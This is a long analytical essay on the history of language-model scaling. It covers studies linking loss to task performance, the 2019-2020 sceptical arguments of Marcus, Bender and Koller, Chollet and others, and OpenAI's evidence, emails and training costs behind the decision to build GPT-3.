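Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a likely mechanism for the emergence of new abilities. They studied language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten separately trained copies of each size. Some of the smaller copies never learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. All the copies with 160 million or more parameters did, and larger models tended to learn sooner. The skill appeared abruptly, when several attention heads began to focus on the relevant earlier tokens. When the team gave these later attention patterns to a copy from just before that point, it could do most of what the later copy could. Larger models seem to learn such patterns more reliably, which gives some reason to expect new abilities from scale. But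 chance still affects what each run learns, and a laboratory may be able to afford only one run at full size.

### Models with equal loss

If loss determines abilities, two models with the same loss should do equally well on tasks. Du and colleagues found that they did, whatever their size and number of training tokens, as long as the training text, vocabulary and architecture were the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for several ways of stretching limited training data: all the runs fell on one curve of task performance against loss.

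*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the training text determines how loss on one kind of text translates into loss on another, while model size, vocabulary and even large differences in architecture usually have little effect. This implies that GPT-2's results were a better guide to a larger model trained on the same web pages than to GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on a different mixture of text.

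Further training also weakens the link between lower loss and useful abilities. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models adapted better to new tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, and that models kept improving at tasks after their loss had stopped falling. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found pairs of models in which the one with the lower loss did worse after fine-tuning. The model with the lowest loss therefore doesn't always make the best product.

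### How well loss predicts task scores

Researchers still disagree about how predictable task scores are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a simple curve as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

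Small changes in a study's design could change its findings. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which offered a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Measuring loss on different text could even reverse which of two training collections seemed better for a task. The 39% figure is the share of tasks that are predictable, and a larger share improve. A task on which models suddenly succeed counts as unpredictable, even though a developer may want that improvement.

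Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. Working at Apple, they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy Q directly from compute, without going through the loss:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

The constants A and α differ for each benchmark, and for multiple-choice tests the team first adjusted Q so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions missed by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on mathematical word problems. Predicting the loss first and then the accuracy worked less well, because the errors from the two steps compounded.

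The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the Apple team kept the training recipe fixed and left out of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing. Averaging over many tasks also helps, as *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) confirms earlier findings that the average is easier to predict than single benchmarks, which fluctuate far more than the loss does. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, now rely on the rule that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". Under that rule, loss is a good way to compare two designs, though it is a poor guide to what either will be able to do.

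### A forecast from early 2020

In February 2020, a careful forecaster could have predicted scores on some tasks. Extending NVIDIA's and Microsoft's results to 175 billion parameters gives a perplexity of 7.0 to 8.6 on WikiText-103. If accuracy on LAMBADA rises 29 percentage points for each nat of loss removed, that implies 73% to 79%, up from Turing-NLG's 68%. The forecaster could also have expected more sensible conversation and, after fine-tuning, better scores on most tests of language understanding. Smaller models already did much better than guessing on all of these tasks, and had improved as their loss fell.

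The GPT-2 results on WinoGrande showed no trend that a forecaster could reliably extend. The best model scored 4.4 points above what it would have scored by always choosing the more frequent option, so the rule that Krajewski and colleagues later adopted would have excluded every GPT-2 result. Measuring the probability that the models gave to the right answers might have helped, since this can reveal progress that accuracy misses, but that measure also stayed flat on the exam questions that Du and colleagues studied. A forecast for WinoGrande that reflected this uncertainty would have ranged from no improvement to a large one.

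Few-shot learning was even harder to forecast, because researchers had hardly measured it. A forecaster could reasonably have thought that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 would probably do some things that GPT-2 could not, but could not have said which things, or been sure that anyone would pay for them. If GPT-3 had performed poorly without further training, OpenAI could have fine-tuned it, and there was much stronger evidence that larger models did better after fine-tuning.

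## The case against scaling in 2019 and 2020

While OpenAI was working on GPT-3, linguists, cognitive scientists and the head of AI at Facebook gave reasons to doubt that larger models were a good investment. Some made predictions that could be checked against later models, others made claims about understanding or intelligence that could not be settled by test scores, and a few did both in the same paper.

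### How much text grammar would take

English verbs agree with their subjects, which gives researchers a simple test of grammar. A good language model should give "The author laughs" a higher probability than "The author laugh". The test gets harder when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the movie that the guards like has drama". Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, used this test to find out whether bigger networks and more text would be enough for models to learn grammar, or whether they needed a better design.

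"Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models" (2019) tested 125 LSTMs on grammatical agreement. The models were trained on Wikipedia text, five for each combination of five widths (100 to 1,600 units per layer) and five amounts of text (2 million to 80 million words). Accuracy rose with width up to 400 units and then stopped rising. More text clearly improved accuracy between 2 and 10 million words and again between 20 and 40 million, but not between 10 and 20 million or between 40 and 80 million. On sentences like "the movies the security guard has are good", accuracy levelled off at around 70%, where guessing gives 50%.

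To estimate how much text would be enough, the team assumed that every further doubling would remove the same share of the errors, r, as the doubling from 20 to 40 million words. Reducing the error rate from e to a target e* then takes

$$k=\frac{\ln(e^{*}/e)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

doublings. By this estimate, every construction on which the LSTMs still did worse than people would need more than 10 billion tokens, and for 99.99% accuracy most would need trillions. The team considered this an impractical amount of text.

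The estimates depend heavily on which doubling sets r. The paper's appendix repeats the calculation with the other two:

| Construction | Tokens needed, from 10→20 million | From 20→40 million | From 40→80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the movie that the guards like has" | 7×10²⁰ | 2×10¹⁰ | 2×10¹⁰ |
| The same without "that" | 10³⁸ | 4×10¹⁰ | 2×10¹⁶ |
| "the authors laugh and have" | Never | 9×10³¹ | 10²² |

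In the second row the answers differ by a factor of more than 10²⁷, so the method could not distinguish a practical amount of text from an impossible one. Ten billion tokens was within reach in 2019, since GPT-2's training text was already about that size. A month later Google announced T5, which had processed a trillion tokens.

The comparison with transformers was more worrying for OpenAI. GPT-1 and BERT had trained on far more text than the LSTMs, yet they did no better on seven of ten kinds of agreement. But the comparison was rough, because the transformers' scores came from another study that scored models differently. BERT was also given only the words before the verb, although it had trained with the words on both sides.

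The pessimism about grammar did not last long. Four months later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, wrote that GPT-2's sentences were almost always grammatical. His observation didn't directly retest the earlier claim, because a model writing freely can avoid the hardest constructions. The complaint about efficiency has held up better, since no child needs anything like GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to learn English. But the bet on scaling could succeed without models learning as efficiently as children, as long as enough text existed.

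### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Two papers from 2019 showed that a model can score well on a test without the skill the test is supposed to measure. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined a test in which a model has to find the missing step of an argument. In one question, the argument is that people can choose not to use Google, so it is not a harmful monopoly. The model has to decide whether the argument assumes that other search engines don't redirect to Google, or that they all do.

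BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training. Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was often a clue to the answer. In 64% of the questions it appeared in only one of the two options, and that option was right 61% of the time. BERT still reached 71% when given only the two options, without the claim and reason needed to choose between them. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every question with the claim negated and the other option correct, so that no single word in the options favoured either answer. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing.

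In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were using a shortcut and assuming that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. In the MNLI training data, 2,158 examples fit this shortcut and only 261 contradict it. The team generated 30,000 new sentence pairs, and in half of them the shortcut and two narrower versions of it give the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

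BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On the pairs where the shortcuts fail, BERT and three older models mostly scored below 10%, far worse than guessing. When the second sentence was the first with its subject and object swapped, BERT got every pair wrong. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of the new pairs, and linguists averaged 97%.

These results weakened some of the best evidence that lower loss brings useful abilities. MNLI was one of the tests on which BERT had improved each time its loss fell, and part of that improvement may have come from getting better at finding shortcuts. Niven and Kao noticed that BERT relied less on the word "not" than a simpler model did, and concluded that stronger learners can exploit subtler cues. If so, scaling up could make shortcuts harder to detect.

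But McCoy and colleagues also found that the failures came largely from the training examples. When they added 30,000 pairs of the new kind, equal to about 8% of the original training set, BERT did very well on the new test. It did not always generalize to kinds of sentence left out of the added pairs, and it still scored 0% on one of these. Other research had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects in agreement tests, so it probably had the information it needed, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that information.

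This was especially a problem for fine-tuning. A model that answers from a prompt, as OpenAI intended GPT-3 to, isn't trained on thousands of labelled examples and so can't learn their quirks, though it can still use giveaways that are common in ordinary text. Neither paper predicted how larger models would do, so later progress does not refute what they found about BERT.

### Marcus's prompts to GPT-2

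Marcus made a broader objection in January 2020 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. The essay starts from an old dispute about whether the mind needs built-in structure or learns nearly everything from experience, a view usually attributed to the philosopher John Locke. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or concepts of space, time or objects, so Marcus treated it as a test of Locke's view. Marcus considered the test generous because few systems, if any, had trained on larger datasets. If GPT-2 still could not keep track of simple events, Marcus argued, it was time to invest in other approaches.

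To show that it couldn't, Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginnings of short texts to continue. The blogger Scott Alexander later gave nine of these prompts to an improved version of GPT-3 and published the results in *My Bet* (2022).

| Prompt | GPT-2's continuation | Improved GPT-3's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five trophies | Three |
| One cookie on each of four plates | 24 cookies | 4 |
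| Keys left in a pub before going home | On an "old genie" in a tower in England | In my purse |
| What remains after a water bottle breaks | Six to eight drops of beer | A third of a litre |
| Drinking bottles of hydrochloric acid | You get sick of it fast | You will probably die |
| An anvil dropped on a foot | The foot will cramp up | It will bleed |
| Language of someone from Mykonos | Creole | Greek |
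| Language of someone from Trenton | Spanish | Spanish |
| Language of someone from Hamburg | English | German |

Marcus listed GPT-2's fluency, ability to stay on topic and tolerance of typing errors among its strengths. But its answers changed from one trial to the next, and it scored only about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark he had presented in December 2019.

In part of the essay, Marcus replied to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had said that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus objected that people constantly understand sentences they did not predict, such as a surprising line of Shakespeare. This shows that people can understand without predicting, but it doesn't refute Sutskever's claim that a machine would need understanding to predict perfectly. No real model predicts perfectly, so neither side could test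 that claim.

Marcus's premise that the GPT-2 experiment had been generous with data and compute could be checked at the time, and it was wrong. T5's training text was almost 20 times the size of GPT-2's, and AlphaGo Zero had used many times more compute than GPT-2. Marcus also did not compare GPT-2 with the smaller models in the series, so his examples showed that it was unreliable, but not whether models became more reliable as they grew.

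The first people to try the prompts on GPT-3 found large improvements. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a forum post from 2020, reports that the model handled every example tried so far. In June 2020, Gwern's *GPT-3* also reported progress on logic and common sense, and attributed some of the remaining failures to the way the software splits text into tokens.

Alexander counted between five and seven of the nine later answers as right, depending on how strictly one judges the anvil and Trenton answers. Any model whose answers vary will look better on prompts chosen because an earlier model failed them, but that can't explain a gain this large. If GPT-2 got one such prompt in five right, as on Marcus's benchmark, it would get five or more of nine right only about 2% of the time. Some of the prompts were also poor tests of reasoning. Someone from Trenton, New Jersey, who mentions being fluent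 in a language probably doesn't mean English. When Alexander asked the question more directly, GPT-3 answered "English".

Marcus was not persuaded. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports new failures from 157 tests that a colleague with access to GPT-3 ran for Marcus and Davis in August 2020. In one test, a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on the improved version of GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6.

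*Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander's next post, quotes Marcus's reply. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but saw no sign that either had a model of the world, and he offered to bet that a day with GPT-4 would be enough to find many failures of physical and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because they both expected such failures. It was safe to predict that such models would keep making some mistakes, but that prediction did not help anyone decide whether to build the next one. Alexander also put the questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child also lacked a model of the world.

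### An octopus and a bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however large it is. Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and such intentions concern something outside language.
2. A language model trains only on form, the visible marks of language.
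3. Form alone does not contain enough information to work out how it relates to anything outside itself.

They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, then cuts it and impersonates one of the two. The octopus can make convincing small talk. When the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. But when a bear attacks and the person asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

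Bender and Koller tried the bear scenario on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, half the size of the largest version. One of its five continuations advised taking a stick, punching the bear and running to the store. When they prompted the model with "Three plus five equals", it produced seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

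The first premise is a definition, so no benchmark can refute it. The third is an empirical claim about what text contains, and it is the weakest of the three. In another of their thought experiments, a model trains on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without seeing any of them run, and then has to work out what a program will do. They acknowledged that real code on GitHub includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, but replied that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. However, a model that has to predict the expected output in such a test gets a lower loss if it can work out what the program does. The same is true when ordinary text contains sums and questions along with their answers.

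Bender and Koller expected the objection that a large enough quantity of text would solve the problem. They answered that people constantly say new things, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That follows only if a system without understanding can do nothing but memorise, and a model can also learn rules that apply to new cases.

GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, disproved the claim about arithmetic by adding numbers with several digits. The bear example is a less useful test now because developers have since trained models on images and on people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller had allowed that a system with such additional information might learn meaning, so useful advice from one of these systems would not contradict them. An investor could have accepted their whole argument about meaning and still funded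 GPT-3, because Bender and Koller also accepted that language models might become important components of a system that does understand language, and that models could score well on tests where perfection isn't expected.

### Skill bought with data

François Chollet, a researcher at Google, raised a different problem with test scores in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn, but a machine's skill may instead come from knowledge its developers supplied or from an enormous number of examples. Chollet wrote that unlimited data lets experimenters raise a system's skill as high as they like while hiding how poorly it generalises. He proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

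By this definition, a model trained on a hundred times the data might score better without being more intelligent. But Chollet called skill on a task a "perfectly appropriate" measure when the task itself is the goal. A customer who wants a document summarised does not care how efficiently the model learned to do it. The objection matters more for situations that developers did not foresee, where more data of the same kind may not help.

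Chollet made the idea testable with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. Systems that used large amounts of compute eventually beat the first version, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). In the 2025 competition on a later, harder version, ARC-AGI-2, the best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles. That result is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

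The history of ARC supports both sides. Neural networks solved puzzles that Chollet had designed to resist brute force, but the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. A high score therefore does not necessarily show intelligence as Chollet defines it, which is efficiency at acquiring new skills. ARC results cannot settle whether that definition is right, and the test may mainly measure aptitude for one type of puzzle.

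### The price of the next experiment

Jérôme Pesenti, Facebook's vice-president for AI, doubted that anyone could keep paying for more compute. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019), Pesenti said in July 2019 that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment. Pesenti still saw gains from more compute but thought tenfold growth every year was "just not possible". In a Wired interview that December, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*, Pesenti said that top experiments might cost seven figures but never nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that", and that the field would hit a wall at some point.

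Pesenti was right that growth would slow, but wrong about the spending limit. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4 works out to about 350 million chip-hours at 400 teraflop/s per chip, a reasonable speed for recent hardware. Even at one dollar per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $350 million.

The warning was also not an argument against GPT-3 itself, because Pesenti said companies were already spending as much as its final training run would have cost. At NVIDIA's measured speed and one to three dollars per GPU-hour, that run would have cost $3 million to $9 million.

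Others objected to the energy use. In June 2019, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated that an automated search, which trained many versions of a transformer to find a good design, had emitted about as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. VentureBeat linked the figure to systems like GPT-2, but their estimate for training BERT once was hundreds of times lower. The emissions were a reason to ask whether the results justified them, but they weren't evidence that larger models would perform badly.

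In July 2020 Neil Thompson and colleagues combined the two concerns in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They argued that progress in many areas depended on ever more compute, and that this was becoming economically and environmentally unsustainable. They and OpenAI largely agreed about the facts. By OpenAI's own scaling law, cutting the loss by 10% took about eight times the compute. The two groups disagreed about whether the improvement would be worth the extra compute, a question they could not settle by measuring loss.

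### Whether scale deserves the credit

*larger language models may disappoint you*, a blog post written after GPT-3, predicted that bigger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and would achieve little with it. That forecast was wrong about GPT-3's descendants, as AI systems now prove theorems that had been open for decades.

The theorem-proving systems do not show that making GPT-3 larger would have been enough. Developers first train today's systems to predict text, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but they then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, and let the model write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. To find out what scale contributed on its own, researchers would have to give the same compute to a model trained only to predict text and test it without the long reasoning.

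The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 comes closer to testing size alone, because OpenAI kept nearly the same design and training task, but the training text also changed. The improved version that Alexander tested is weaker evidence, since by 2022 OpenAI was also training its models to follow instructions. The original GPT-3's answers to Marcus's prompts and the sums that Bender and Koller thought impossible are therefore better evidence for scaling than many more impressive later results.

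The additions could be taken as support for the sceptics. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed a hybrid approach that combines learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. According to the 2026 survey of ARC, the best systems combine program synthesis, in which a system writes a small program to solve each puzzle, with further adaptation during the test. This partly resembles his proposal, but current language models learn to reason mainly through more training, whereas Marcus wanted researchers to build much of the structure in.

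In 2022, Alexander tried to make this disagreement precise with forecasts about the first system that most people would accept as artificial general intelligence. He gave a 90% chance that it would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and 66% that it would do so without deliberately added symbolic components of the sort Marcus favours. He gave only a 40% chance that it would need no further major change in approach, so even someone who expected deep learning to lead to such a system could doubt that scale would be enough.

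Some critics now make an argument that does not depend on models failing. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that neural networks can combine known parts in new ways, but objects that nothing in their design guarantees that they will, and it regards the techniques developers have added as patches. The paper also cites the networks' persistent difficulty with ARC as support, but new results can overturn that claim. The argument about guarantees is harder to test, because a system could succeed every time even if its architecture did not guarantee success.

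Pesenti has changed emphasis as well. In *Jerome Pesenti — Large Language Models, PyTorch, and Meta*, a Weights & Biases interview he gave after leaving his job as a vice-president at Meta, he was excited by the progress of large language models but still sceptical of the term "AGI".

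## What the people who made the bet relied on

In 2017, before OpenAI had published GPT-1, its leaders decided that they needed far more compute. In their emails at the time, they justified the spending with games and robots and hardly mentioned language models. In later interviews and testimony, some of them have described an early, general belief in scale. People looking back on a successful bet may remember more confidence than they had, so the date of each piece of evidence matters.

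### Emails from 2016 to 2018

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and major donor, that nobody could build human-level AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. He thought large clusters were worth having but would "play a less important role." By June 2017 Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. Engineers had recently learned to combine hundreds of GPUs in one experiment, so experiments could be 100 times larger without taking longer.

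A month later Sutskever asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI selected these emails and published them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) while Musk was suing it, but they still show what people wrote before they knew how the bet would turn out.

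Most of the forecasts in the July 2017 email were wrong or years too early. Sutskever expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would prove a long-standing theorem, win programming contests consistently and power convincing chatbots. By July 2020 only the chatbots had come close. He also expected deep-learning hardware to get ten times faster every year for four or five years, which would make it at least 10,000 times faster. Judging by the speeds that engineers measured with large models, the gain from the V100 of 2017 to the A100s that Meta used in late 2021 was about fourfold.

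OpenAI's main plan was self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other. It was using self-play to train a bot for the video game Dota 2, and separately teaching a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, called self-play a "credible path" that Dota and AlphaGo had validated. Even in December 2018, two months before GPT-2, co-founder Sam Altman began an update to Musk with Dota and robot hands, then reported fast progress on language and hoped for short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the following year.

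OpenAI believed in compute before it committed to language models, which were one of several projects. This made the bet safer, because OpenAI did not have to predict which project would benefit most from more compute.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, recalls setting out the general idea in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients. In an early 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei remembered seven:

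1. The amount of raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality and breadth of the data.
4. The length of training.
5. An objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or winning a game.
6. and 7. Normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a network in a range where training stays stable.

Amodei dates the document to 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had "just come out", and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He also says that a well-known essay from March 2019 appeared "a couple years later", which fits 2017 better. GPT-1 was OpenAI's first strong evidence that one language model could be adapted to many tasks, so the date determines whether Amodei anticipated that result or may have been generalising from it.

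The list was more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. It did not predict how much a given increase in compute would achieve and, as Amodei remembers it, included no rule for dividing compute between model size and training tokens. It was also hard to refute, because anyone could explain a failure by pointing to a missing ingredient. In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei said that many people saw robotics as a counterexample, but he blamed a lack of data, and he may have been right.

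Amodei's accounts of what convinced him differ. In the 2023 interview with Patel, he said his view had formed gradually between 2014 and 2017. At Baidu he had added layers and data to a speech recogniser and seen consistent gains, and he later saw the same pattern in Dota and robotics. GPT-1 then persuaded him that a good language model was "halfway to everywhere". But in Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), he said GPT-2 was what convinced him. Although its translations into French were terrible, he thought further scaling "absolutely has to work". In 2026 he remembered putting the odds in 2019 at only 50%.

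These accounts are consistent if the 50% referred to scaling leading all the way to extremely capable AI, not to whether the next model would improve. They still give little evidence that he knew what GPT-3 would be able to do. He told Midha that its ability to write simple Python programs had really surprised him.

### Speech, images, Go and Dota

The argument from other fields became widely known in March 2019, when the AI researcher Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). The essay argued that over 70 years, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Its cases include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision (Matuschak, *Rich Sutton*). The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019).

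Sutton's argument supports training a general model instead of building in rules of grammar, but it gives less support for spending a hundred times more on that model at once. His main reason was that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually does better. GPT-3 used 3,800 times the compute of GPT-1 less than two years later, and falling prices explain only a small part of that increase. Sutton did not become an enthusiast for language models. Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, paraphrases him as objecting that a system with the core of human learning would not need so much data and compute.

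Speech and image recognition were the closest analogies to language, because those systems also learned from material that people had produced. Their progress was a good reason to expect language models to improve steadily, but it was a poor guide to how fast. Baidu's exponents imply that a hundred times as much data cuts an image classifier's error by 76% but a word-level language model's loss by only 26%. Error and loss are different measures, but the gap is large enough to show that success with images did not guarantee equally fast progress with text.

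The results in Go apply less well to language models. AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data, and the rules of Go determined exactly who had won, whereas predicting text better is not the same as giving better answers.

Dota has the same limitation, but it seems to have had the most influence inside OpenAI. Brockman testified in 2026 that the first Dota bot trained on 16 processor cores, that the team doubled the number every week, and that the bot became twice as good each time, without the gains ever levelling off (Lawler and Lopatto, 2026). In the emails, Sutskever wrote in June 2017 that every Dota experiment used more than 1,000 cores, which roughly fits Brockman's account, since six doublings of 16 give 1,024. But "twice as good" has no clear meaning without a scale, and a steady gain over six doublings is weak evidence of what the next hundredfold increase would do in a different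 field.

Brockman was testifying as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not confirm their recollections about scaling.

People had also chosen all these analogies in hindsight, from fields where more compute had worked. A fair test would have included fields where more compute had achieved little, and checked whether anyone could have told the two groups apart beforehand.

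### Money before evidence

OpenAI committed to raising large sums before it had much evidence about language models. It realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, according to its *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024). As a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more than seven times what donors had given.

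Musk had been sceptical. In December 2018 he wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk had also called a forerunner of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better.

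OpenAI's staff disagreed about how fast AI would advance. They voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* that half of them expected it within 15 years. That was an unusually bold view for the time, but they were not voting on whether larger language models would lead to AGI.

### What each model cost

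The money for the models themselves was spent in much smaller amounts. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay first written in 2020, Gwern puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. Andrej Karpathy estimates $43,000 for GPT-2. The other costs in the table are rough estimates that assume GPT-3's price of about $1,400 per PF-day.

| Training runs | Compute (PF-days) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
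| GPT-1, June 2018 | 0.96 | $1,300 |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Tens | $43,000 |
| Largest model in the scaling-law study, one standard run | 14 | $19,000 |
| Seven smaller versions of GPT-3 | 516 | $700,000 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3,640 | $5 million |

Each step gave OpenAI a chance to stop. It used GPT-1 and GPT-2 to test whether learning to predict text helped with other tasks, and the scaling-law study measured how fast loss fell with scale. OpenAI could then use the smaller versions of GPT-3 to check whether the trend held on GPT-3's training text. If it trained those first, it could have found a serious problem after using about an eighth of the total compute for training all the versions.

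GPT-3 cost more than 100 times as much as GPT-2, but this was not a large sum for OpenAI. Brockman testified that OpenAI had spent about $30 million on computing in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The final run of GPT-3 cost about a sixth of that, or half a percent of Microsoft's investment. This does not include salaries, failed experiments or the cluster itself.

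At that price, OpenAI did not need to be confident of success. At the 50% chance Amodei remembered, a $5 million run would break even on average if success were worth $10 million. At 10%, success would need to be worth only $50 million. Training GPT-3 therefore took much less conviction than restructuring the company and raising a billion dollars.

### Gwern's argument about conviction

Although GPT-3 was cheap, richer companies did not build it first. Gwern's explanation is that OpenAI's rivals had the money, the hardware and the people, but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Sutskever, whom Gwern quotes, gives a similar account of deep learning in general. He says the ideas already existed, but the field lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work.

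Gwern calls this belief the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales well, they can keep training larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to fit enough varied data. Gwern's argument for text starts with an untrained model, which needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning words and the links between them brings it to about 2. The remaining patterns are rarer and harder to learn. A model that always picks the right pronoun for a character saves less than 0.02 bits per character of text over one that guesses, and keeping track of who is alive in a story saves even less. People need only about 0.7 bits, so Gwern concludes that a model that predicted text as well as they do would have to understand nearly everything that they do.

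Gwern had not found this argument convincing before GPT-3, because learning the hard parts might have taken more text than exists, or impossibly large networks. Results from Megatron-LM, T5, Meena and Turing-NLG had also led Gwern to think the curves were starting to bend. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively.

The essay also overstates the improvement. It says GPT-3 cut GPT-2's loss by about half, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was 2.30, so the reduction was about a quarter. Even that comparison is approximate, because the two figures come from different collections of text.

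Rivals' actions before GPT-3 mostly fit Gwern's explanation. Google had used up to half of GPT-3's compute on Meena, and Microsoft had run models with 100 billion parameters just to time them. Gwern thought that Google's researchers were too focused on products, and that DeepMind held a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which compute is mainly a tool for finding the right algorithms. But Sutskever took nearly the same position as DeepMind in a July 2017 email, where he listed several missing ideas and predicted that researchers would find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware. OpenAI's stronger belief in simply enlarging one model seems to have developed later, as results came in.

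Incentives may explain the bet as much as conviction does. Gwern points out that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by trying another. A lab in that position can reasonably take a bet that a better-placed rival would turn down, even if both agree on the odds.

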